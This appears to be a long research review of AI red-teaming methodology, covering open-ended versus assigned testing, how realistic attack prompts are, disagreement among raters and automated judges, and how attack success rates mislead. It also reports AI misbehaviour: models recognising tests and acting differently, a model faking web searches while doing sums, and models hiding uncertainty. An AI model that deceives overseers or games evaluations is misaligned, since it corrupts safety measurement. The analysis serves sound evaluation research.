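Some developers have started to recruit testers from outside the company. Microsoft says that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar brought together cybersecurity experts when he formed its AI Red Team in 2018. In July 2026 the company announced the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains the change by saying that finding some failures requires specialist knowledge, several languages or familiarity with a region, which "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

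Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part in red teaming directly. Pistorius (2026) reports that one laboratory, at the University of Washington, received $25,000. The gifts come without conditions, so the researchers can decide what to study. This gives them more freedom than Anthropic's open-ended instructions gave its testers, but Microsoft still chose the laboratories, and they don't have to test a Microsoft product. The network seems more likely than the gifts to change what Microsoft's own exercises cover. The announcement includes no results from either.

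### The case for assigning targets

An organiser who doesn't want to depend on the testers' choices can assign the targets, as STAR did. A program wrote its testers' assignments by filling in templates at random. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind model, averaging about 16 turns each.

The main advantage of assigning targets is that the organiser can ensure there are enough attempts of each kind to compare. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the model produced hate or stereotypes when they looked at race or gender separately, but they did find differences when they looked at combinations. The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Nobody would have noticed this if testers had chosen their own targets, unless they had attacked every combination often enough and in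 similar enough ways. Using similar assignments also makes different exercises easier to compare.

Recruitment still limited what STAR could probe. It spread its attacks fairly evenly across the groups it covered, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The researchers wanted members of each group to judge the attacks on it, but couldn't recruit enough people from those three.

To check whether assignments narrow the search, Weidinger and colleagues mapped STAR's conversations by meaning, along with samples from Anthropic's exercise and from a 2023 public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They divided the map into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters for each exercise contained 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR was about as concentrated as Anthropic's exercise and more concentrated than DEF CON's. The exercises differed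 more in their subjects. STAR's conversations were mainly about racial and gender bias and medicine, as its designers intended. Anthropic's were mainly about crime, other malicious requests and sexual fiction, and DEF CON's were mainly about personal data, passwords and the model's own training.

Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The evidence is suggestive, but the exercises involved different models and people. Counting the conversations in each cluster also doesn't show whether anyone discovered a new kind of failure. A better test would randomly give comparable testers open-ended or directed assignments, have them attack the same model, and count the distinct problems each group found.

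### The case for leaving testers free, and for doing both

The best argument for open-ended testing is that it can find harms that aren't on anyone's list. STAR allowed for some surprises, because its testers also reported when the model broke a rule other than the one they were assigned, but those rules all came from the company's own policy.

Freedom to choose what to test matters most for testers who know more than the organiser. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under detailed instructions, and suggest offering them the assignments as starting points. If a pharmacist notices that a chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, it would be a waste to make her drop the subject because her next assignment is about hate speech.

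Letting testers choose what to test makes the results harder to sort. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues collected real conversations and then grouped them into six kinds of risk. The researchers point out that categories made this way depend more on the judgement of the person sorting.

Combining the two designs also means that once open-ended testers have discovered a problem, directed testers can find out how often it happens and whom it affects. If a few free conversations turn up cruelty to animals, the organiser can add it to the list from which the program builds its assignments. Weidinger and colleagues designed their templates to accept new entries, and give caste and age as examples.

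The open-ended part would also benefit from a limit on how many attacks each tester can make, so that 50 people don't choose most of the topics. How to divide the time depends on what the developer needs to know. If the developer is comparing a new version of a chatbot with the last one, most of the testing should be directed. A model with an unfamiliar ability needs more open-ended testing, preferably by people with varied training.

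## Does letting testers choose bring an evaluation closer to real use?

One argument for open-ended red teaming is that it resembles the way people really use a chatbot:

1. Users bring goals that the developer didn't foresee.
2. They talk with the chatbot over several turns and adapt to its replies.
3. Testers who choose their own topics and methods do the same.
4. So their findings should predict failures in use better than a fixed list of prompts does.

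The premises are roughly right, but testers can talk like users and still want something different. A customer who asks a furniture shop's chatbot about a bookcase wants to put it up safely, while a tester wants the chatbot to give a bad answer.

### A prompt that helped on fixed tests but not against people

The main early evidence for the argument comes from Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Ganguli and colleagues gave the prompted model 14 example conversations to imitate and the plain model only one, which was enough to make it hold a conversation. In earlier work with fixed tests, Anthropic's researchers had found that the longer prompt reduced toxic language surprisingly well, especially in the largest model.

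The prompt's benefit disappeared when people attacked the models live. Testers reported about the same success against the plain and prompted models, and the harmlessness scores hardly differed. At the largest size, where the prompt had looked most useful, the plain model scored as less harmful than the prompted one.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the live attacks. Those prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 drawn from web text, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. A live tester who gets a polite reply can try something else, while a fixed test just continues to the next prompt.

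This is plausible, but the two tests also measured different things. An automated scorer rates toxicity by how rude or hateful a text sounds, so courteous advice on robbing a bank would score low. The live testers would have counted the same advice as a successful attack. The prompt may have made the model more polite without making it less willing to help with a crime. It also included an instruction to be helpful, which could have made the model more willing to help people with bad intentions.

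Scoring each conversation by its worst reply could also have hidden an improvement in typical replies, but using the average score gave much the same results. To tell the remaining explanations apart, researchers would have to run the fixed prompts and the live attacks on the same models and have the same judge score both.

Whichever explanation is right, a developer who relied on the toxicity test would have overestimated how well the prompt worked. The comparison shows that a fixed test can be a poor guide to what happens under attack. But it included no ordinary users, so it doesn't establish which of the two methods comes closer to everyday use.

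### Why testers can't show how common a failure is

The share of conversations that go wrong is the frequency of each kind of request multiplied by the model's failure rate on it, added up over all kinds of request. Red teaming provides information about the failure rates, at least for the wordings that testers tried, but almost none about how often people make each kind of request.

Suppose that 5,000 of every 100,000 conversations with the shop's chatbot are about refunds, and the chatbot gets 1% of them wrong. Another ten are about fixing a bookcase to the wall, and it gets 90% of those wrong. Customers will get 50 bad answers about refunds and nine about bookcases. A tester who tries each subject ten times will probably see around nine bad answers on bookcases and none on refunds. The shop should still correct the bookcase advice first, because a falling bookcase can kill a child. But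 it can't use the tester's results to estimate how many customers have had bad advice.

Anthropic's testers reported a success rate of about 35%, but they were paid to try to cause failures. An ordinary user's chance of encountering a failure could have been far lower.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog says that what a failure found in an audit reveals about deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside it. Researchers have started to gather evidence on both questions.

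### How closely attacks resemble real conversations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and by meaning, using a language model. On both measures, similarity was about 0.06 between the attack prompts and the real queries, compared with 0.18 or 0.19 among the attack prompts.

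The attack prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This isn't very surprising, since a collection of recipe questions would probably show a similar gap. But the gap means that a score on these prompts can't be treated as an estimate of how the model behaves in general use. Kaur points out that even a perfect score doesn't establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment without some assumption linking the test prompts to real ones.

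Kaur also warns that researchers can't learn anything about real attackers from ordinary queries. A set of attack prompts could be very different from everyday conversation but still resemble what criminals type, as its designers intended. To check whether it does, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and she doesn't know of one. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

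The "ordinary" queries didn't fully represent everyday use either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of evaluation sessions. Its conversations come from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, and include many adversarial and explicit prompts. Attack prompts may therefore differ from everyday use more than Kaur's figures suggest.

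Kaur's comparison involved only fixed sets, so it can't show whether letting testers choose brings an evaluation closer to real use. The best evidence on that comes from Weidinger and colleagues, who found a lack of attacks involving software in Anthropic's red teaming. The testers were free to choose their topics, and software is now one of the main things people use language models for.

Testers' conversations can also differ from ordinary use in length. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean attacks written by the developer's annotators or collected at an in-house red-teaming event. Of these, 78% ran over several turns, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 67% of that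 sample had no more than two messages from the user, and about 3% consisted only of a greeting. Anthropic's conversations, at one to four turns, were closer in length to the WildChat sample than the Korean attacks were.

Test designers also disagree about how people misuse models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) is a fixed test that draws partly on reports of real AI incidents. A model writes its prompts, following instructions to use one to three direct sentences and no role-play because "Real users type concise requests, not essays." That may be true of most users, but someone determined to get help with a fraud has a reason to keep trying. They also need the help to work, whereas a paid tester can stop once a reply looks bad enough.

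### Failures that need no attacker

Many failures happen to people who aren't trying to cause them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 started using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's researchers call this calculator hacking, and nobody had to trick the model into it. OpenAI also tracks cases in which a model hides its uncertainty, makes up facts or promises to carry on with a task in the background.

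Anthropic's instructions gave its testers little reason to look for any of these. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the problem to red teaming's military and security origins, which encourage people to think of harm as the work of a hostile actor. They argue that this draws attention away from harms built into the system. One of their examples, which involves no attacker, is a study by Hofmann and others that found language models assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of standard American English.

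It makes sense to remove the attacks before studying failures of this kind. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations with tags such as "adversarial" or "explicit" and sampled 100,000 of the remaining English ones. An organiser could also ask red teamers to behave like ordinary customers part of the time, though they would still have to guess what customers do. The STAR exercise did this by asking some testers to be only mildly adversarial.

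### The objection that failures are a poor measure of ability

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) raised a more general objection to tests built from a model's failures. They were writing about tests of skills such as reading comprehension. Models had begun to get nearly perfect scores on the standard tests, so some researchers were building new ones from questions that an existing model got wrong.

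Suppose a model understands negation well but struggles with dates. A test made only of questions it gets wrong will have many questions about dates and few about negation. A second model that is very bad at negation can then get a high score, because few questions test for that weakness. The test no longer measures the ability it was meant to measure. Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests reward developers for making a model that fails differently, even if it is no better.

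Some experimental evidence supports this. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that two adversarially constructed tests lowered scores broadly, but disproportionately for the model used to build them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the same method could produce a test on which a careful human would score zero, so the absolute scores don't measure ability.

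Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) answered much the same criticism in *Dynabench*, which describes a website where people try to fool a model and other people check that the model really was wrong. They accept that this could produce unnatural questions. Their main reply is that a model's worst-case performance matters more than its average performance if people will rely on it for something critical. They also recommend adding naturally collected questions, having people attack several models at once, and keeping the questions from earlier rounds.

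Both sides have a point, but the objection applies less to live red teaming than to a stored set of successful attacks. Anthropic's testers attacked each model afresh, and the researchers kept both failed and successful attempts. This is close to a competition that Bowman and Dahl say could be useful, which would compare how hard it is to find valid failures in several systems. They would run it occasionally alongside a conventional benchmark.

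Live attacks can still miss whether a model is useful to ordinary customers. Anthropic's testers found the rejection-sampling model hardest to attack, because it showed them only its less harmful drafts. Ganguli and colleagues believe it often stayed harmless by being evasive. A customer with an innocent question might have found it useless, and a red-team score wouldn't have shown this.

### Models that recognise a test

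A model may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell, by comparing real ChatGPT conversations with existing tests covering deception, cheating, mathematics and programming.

| Sign that the model recognises a test | Existing tests | Real conversations |
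|---|---|---|
| Labels the conversation a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| States in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users who were informally trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

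The problem extends beyond one company's models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the models had a 76% to 89% chance of rating the test as more test-like, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests included StrongREJECT, a fixed set of harmful requests. These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

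A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic looked at a model's internal activity and found signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in one programming test, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

Live testers might be harder for a model to recognise than a fixed test. One question that worked well for Li and colleagues was whether a conversation seemed to emerge naturally, with an informal tone and follow-ups that react to the replies. A person improvising an attack produces a conversation with these features. But an attempt to get a model past its restrictions can be conspicuous whoever writes it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam mentioned being tested about as often on most of its safety tests as in normal use, with the exception of the test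 of such attempts. A direct comparison between free testers and real users, with the same model judging both, would settle whether live testers are harder to recognise.

It is less clear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the most blatant hazards may also look the most like tests, which could explain the gap. In one case, the model guessed that it was in a simulation and considered refusing, but poured the liquid anyway.

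Experiments that look for a causal effect also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which explicit statements about being tested had little effect on several open models. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test. In one assessment, reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

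### Sampling real traffic instead

A developer can use real conversations to predict how a model will behave in use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

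They also tried forecasting from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is the closest this work comes to testing the realism argument. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, replayed traffic correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, in the categories where both methods applied. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so the difference must lie largely in choosing prompts for their failures. This is evidence against using a stored set of successful attacks to forecast ordinary use, but the comparison didn't include live testers, who might have done better.

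Forecasts from replayed traffic were also sometimes wrong. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. The method did better on misbehaviours whose rates changed a lot.

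Replay also leaves out how the user would respond to the new model, since each conversation ends after one new reply. A live tester can push further when a reply looks promising. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, so leaving out later turns may matter little for common failures. It probably matters more for harms that a user has to work towards over several turns.

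Replay may also fail to hide that a test is going on. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, but in that check it was continuing conversations it had written itself. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation resembled a test depended partly on which company's model had written the earlier replies. The effect persisted when they regenerated the last nine messages. A new model that continues an old model's conversation might therefore find more clues that it is being tested.

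Outside researchers usually can't get a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tried WildChat as a substitute and found that forecasts based on it were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates. The forecasts were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in chats from 2023.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that an adversarial test ranked models in almost the same order as ordinary chats did. They had a judge rate replies from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a model invents conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models that appeared in both. So attacks may show which of two models behaves better in everyday use, even if they can't show how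 often either one fails. But Sheahan and Carroll also offer another explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. In that case, the agreement is no evidence that ordinary chats reveal the rare dangers Petri was built to find.

Sampling is weakest at finding those dangers. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a sample of a million. Old conversations also contain few requests that depend on a new model's abilities. Bowman and Dahl had noticed a similar limit in tests built from questions people asked a real product, since people ask only for what they think it can do. A red teamer can try a new ability before most users know about it. This is a better reason for letting testers choose than any resemblance to current users. A developer who wants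 to know how often things go wrong should sample traffic as well.

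## What counts as a successful attack, and can success rates be compared?

When an organiser leaves "harmful" undefined, testers can report failures that nobody had thought to list, but two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the attack worked. Rosa gave herself 3 out of 4 for getting the AI to help her cheat in a baking contest with a shop-bought cake. A reviewer who thinks this does no harm might give her 0.

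Ganguli and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. The three reviewers who tagged 1,000 conversations by topic also rated each attack on the 0-to-4 scale that testers had used. Each conversation therefore had four ratings, including the tester's own.

### How far the raters agreed

People who rate at random will still agree sometimes, so researchers usually report a statistic that allows for luck. A common one for three or more raters is Fleiss's kappa:

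κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successes and 65% failures. Two ratings picked at random would match with probability 0.35² + 0.65², or about 0.55. If the actual ratings match 77% of the time, kappa is about 0.49.

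Agreement among Anthropic's four raters, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the tester's own rating. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement.

The 0.32 probably understates how closely the ratings agreed, because the formula treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 4. Judging by the rise to 0.55, testers may have rated their own attacks a little differently than outsiders did, perhaps because they knew what they had been trying to achieve.

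Raters can agree more closely than this. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports 0.80 on a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for ratings of four models that handle images as well as text. But agreement ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o, so agreement about one model can be much weaker than the overall figure.

### Noise to remove, or disagreement to record?

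Many researchers treat disagreement among raters as noise and try to remove it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, two native speakers of each language scored every reply, using written guidelines and worked examples. The researchers required a kappa of at least 0.60 and settled the remaining disputes in a final step.

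Some disagreement is clearly noise. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some of these prompts asked for the same dangerous thing in different words, yet received ratings as much as 100 points apart. It's hard to think of a moral outlook that would justify this difference.

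*PluriHarms* found that people disagreed most about prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm, and that some of the disagreement was related to their personal traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while those with more education tended to give lower ones. Traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, which the researchers attribute to most of the variation being between prompts. The study also had people rate prompts, whereas a red-team judge has to rate a model's replies.

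Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) provide evidence about replies in *DICES Dataset*. They collected ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing careless raters, they had 104 ratings and a safety expert's label for each conversation. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed about 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A developer could therefore make a chatbot look much safer just by replacing the expert with a majority vote. Aroyo and colleagues treat differences between raters as diversity worth preserving, but admit they can't fully separate sincere beliefs from mistakes and poor task design.

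Disagreement can also be greatest for the harms that are easiest to overlook. *DisaBench* (2026) tested models for harm to disabled people, and average agreement about their replies was only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Another rater then judged 57 of the disputed replies harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%. Discarding the disputed replies as unreliable would have removed many of the harmful ones.

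Both views can be right about different cases. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes, unclear rules and real differences in values. They took the ratings that Aroyo and colleagues had collected, and for each person trained a simple model to predict that person's ratings from the content of the conversation. They could then see which features led people to depart from the expert labels:

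- Some people marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions would help with this.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The rules didn't cover this, so someone needs to rewrite them.
- Groups sometimes differed. When a user argued that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. An organiser has to decide whose view to follow, or how to include both.

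Oesterling and colleagues concede that the last two overlap, since anyone who clarifies a rule has to choose between values. The two are even harder to tell apart in Anthropic's exercise. Reviewers had no definition of harm, so an odd rating could be a mistake or a sincere opinion.

An organiser who wants to find unexpected harms should keep every rating, including an objection from only one rater. To calculate a success rate, the organiser has to turn the ratings for each attack into a yes or no. It would help to report the rate under more than one rule, because the share of attacks that a majority of raters called successful could be very different from the share that at least one rater did.

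### What a success rate estimates

Suppose one attack method succeeds against a chatbot 65% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the usual one. The trial's results matter to doctors mainly as evidence about future patients. The figures are estimates of a broader quantity, such as the survival rate among future patients, which statisticians call the estimand.

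An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given the success criteria, the distribution of goals and the testing conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the conclusion being drawn. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

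Their main example is a published comparison of two attack methods against Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But for each harmful request, the researchers collected 392 replies with the newer method, used a program to choose the most promising one, and checked whether it was harmful. With the older method, they checked a single reply.

The number of tries alone could produce a gap of this size. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

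1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two versions of Llama 2. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% under most of the newer method's settings, while the best-of-many rate varied much more.

Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large study of 17 attack methods, in which the best method succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with about 50 tries at each. They sent the same requests without any attack method, 50 times each, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge and their own settings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an elaborate method works should first show that it beats simple repetition.

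Both ways of counting can be reasonable. Someone determined to misuse a model can keep trying, so the best of 392 may be a fair measure of that danger. The result of a single try is more relevant to a person who asks once and gives up. Anthropic's exercise had a mild form of the same issue, because testers saw two replies at every turn.

None of this matters if red teaming is only meant to find examples. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims to show that a failure can happen or to find unexpected problems.

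### When testers choose the goals

In open-ended red teaming, the testers determine the mix of goals by choosing what to try. Two exercises will have different testers, whose choices may reflect different news they read that week, so the two success rates estimate different things even if the instructions are the same.

This can make a safer model look worse. Suppose the furniture shop's new chatbot resists both refund scams and requests for dangerous furniture advice better than the old one, but both versions are more vulnerable to the furniture requests. The old version's testers mostly tried to get refunds. By the time the shop tests the new version, testers have heard about the bookcase, so most of them ask for dangerous furniture advice.

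| | Refund attacks | Successful | Furniture-safety attacks | Successful | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 28% |
| New chatbot | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 42% |

The attack success rate is ten percentage points lower for the new chatbot than for the old one on each kind of attack, but 14 points higher overall, because the new chatbot's testers more often chose goals that are harder for either chatbot to resist. If both groups of testers had divided their attacks equally among the kinds, the success rates would have been 40% for the old chatbot and 30% for the new one.

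The shop could recalculate the rates this way if it had recorded each tester's goal. But this works only for goals that both groups tried, so it leaves out new goals that only one group tried, and open-ended testing is most useful when somebody tries something new. The shop could also assign the goals, as Google DeepMind did in the STAR exercise, but it would lose some of that benefit.

A better remedy is to test both versions in the same exercise and assign each tester to one at random. Testers may still concentrate on the same few kinds of attack, but they will do so about equally for both versions. Random assignment also balances their skill and their ideas of harm. A tester who counts every rude word as a success is equally likely to get either version, so low agreement between raters makes the comparison less precise but doesn't by itself favour one version. Testers also shouldn't know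 which version they have, so that its reputation can't influence them.

Because Anthropic did both, its comparison of model types is much better evidence than a comparison between its success rate and another company's, even though some of the models weren't available from the start.

Even with random assignment, the result applies only to the goals these testers chose. A model that is better at resisting requests for insults may be worse at refusing to write harmful code, which Anthropic's testers never asked for. The mix of goals may also depend on the model, because someone who meets three refusals in a row might pick an easier goal next. And if a few people make most of the attacks, one model can end up with the best attackers by chance. An organiser can reduce the last two problems by randomly assigning a model to each conversation instead of to each person.

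### When the judge makes different mistakes about different models

Random assignment also can't correct a judge that is harsher on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

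In their example, attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With the first model the judge misses more of the real successes, and with the second it raises more false alarms. The following values of *t* and *f* fit their figures:

| | Real successes recognised (*t*) | Failed attacks wrongly counted (*f*) | True rate | Reported rate |
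|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| Second model | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

Knowing that a judge is 80% accurate isn't enough to compare two models' attack success rates, even if it is equally accurate for both. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two automated judges often mislabelled Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

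Anthropic's exercise had a related weakness, because it scored harmlessness with the same preference model that had been used to train the RLHF model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF model should therefore do well on this measure by design. It could in principle have learned to score well in ways that people wouldn't recognise as less harmful. The testers' own ratings don't have this problem, so there is good reason to report both measures.

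Flawed requests can distort success rates, as can a flawed judge. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 "harmful" requests, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them even without an attack. One of the requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. The study also reported that attacks seeking help with political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted, succeeded over 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for one request, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

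### Eight judges, the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, looked at how researchers decide what counts as harmful. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the matter to the model that did the judging. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

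Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same replies with different judges. They used two attack methods on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests for each combination, and scored all 2,080 replies with eight automated judges from the papers. One judge searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply without them as a success. Three were classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack.

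For that attack, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes came from the same 520 Llama 3 replies, of which one judge counted about 10 as harmful and another about 40. These two judges also disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

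The difference between the models in the human labels could easily be due to chance, and the other six judges also put them within a percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation scores a reply without the request that prompted it, and it flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

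All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted ten. But the 112 replies on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labelled harmful.

Some of these differences came from judges applying different standards rather than making mistakes. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others dismissed it as parody. Wan and colleagues explain that a reply can be judged by whether it does what the request said or by whether it could hurt anyone, and that these standards often give different results. Their own human labels used a mixture of the two. A reply to a request about weapons or hacking could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, but fake news had to be believable enough to do harm.

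The success rate also depends on how high a score must be to count as a success. In one test by Wan and colleagues, a judge rated replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5, as some papers do.

The stronger attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the weaker one's, whichever of the eight judges was used. The choice of judge is much more likely to mislead when two models are only a few points apart, as competing models often are.

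Wan and colleagues note several limits. They tested two models, both old by 2026, using two attacks and English requests from one dataset. One person provided the human labels. That person could tell whether code would work but might not spot a false claim about an unfamiliar country, so the researchers treat the labels as a reference point and not as the truth. Their review also left out industry reports and work that doesn't describe itself as red teaming.

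They recommend that researchers:

- state what they count as harmful, including whether it is enough for the model to comply;
- choose a judge that fits this definition, and if possible check it against a small sample that people have labelled;
- report the judge's instructions, model version and cutoff;
- consider repeating any comparison of models or attacks with more than one judge.

Scoring attacks with several automated judges is an easy and sensible check. It can reveal that a conclusion is shaky, but agreement among the judges doesn't make the conclusion right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed with one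 another but were wrong according to the human labels.

That study understates how well judges perform in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, which most judges get right. Wan and colleagues included these refusals in their comparison, and the best judge had a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels.

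When researchers count an attack as successful if any one of many tries works, the judge's false alarms can inflate the success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack relying on many tries had the highest success rate against one model, but came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

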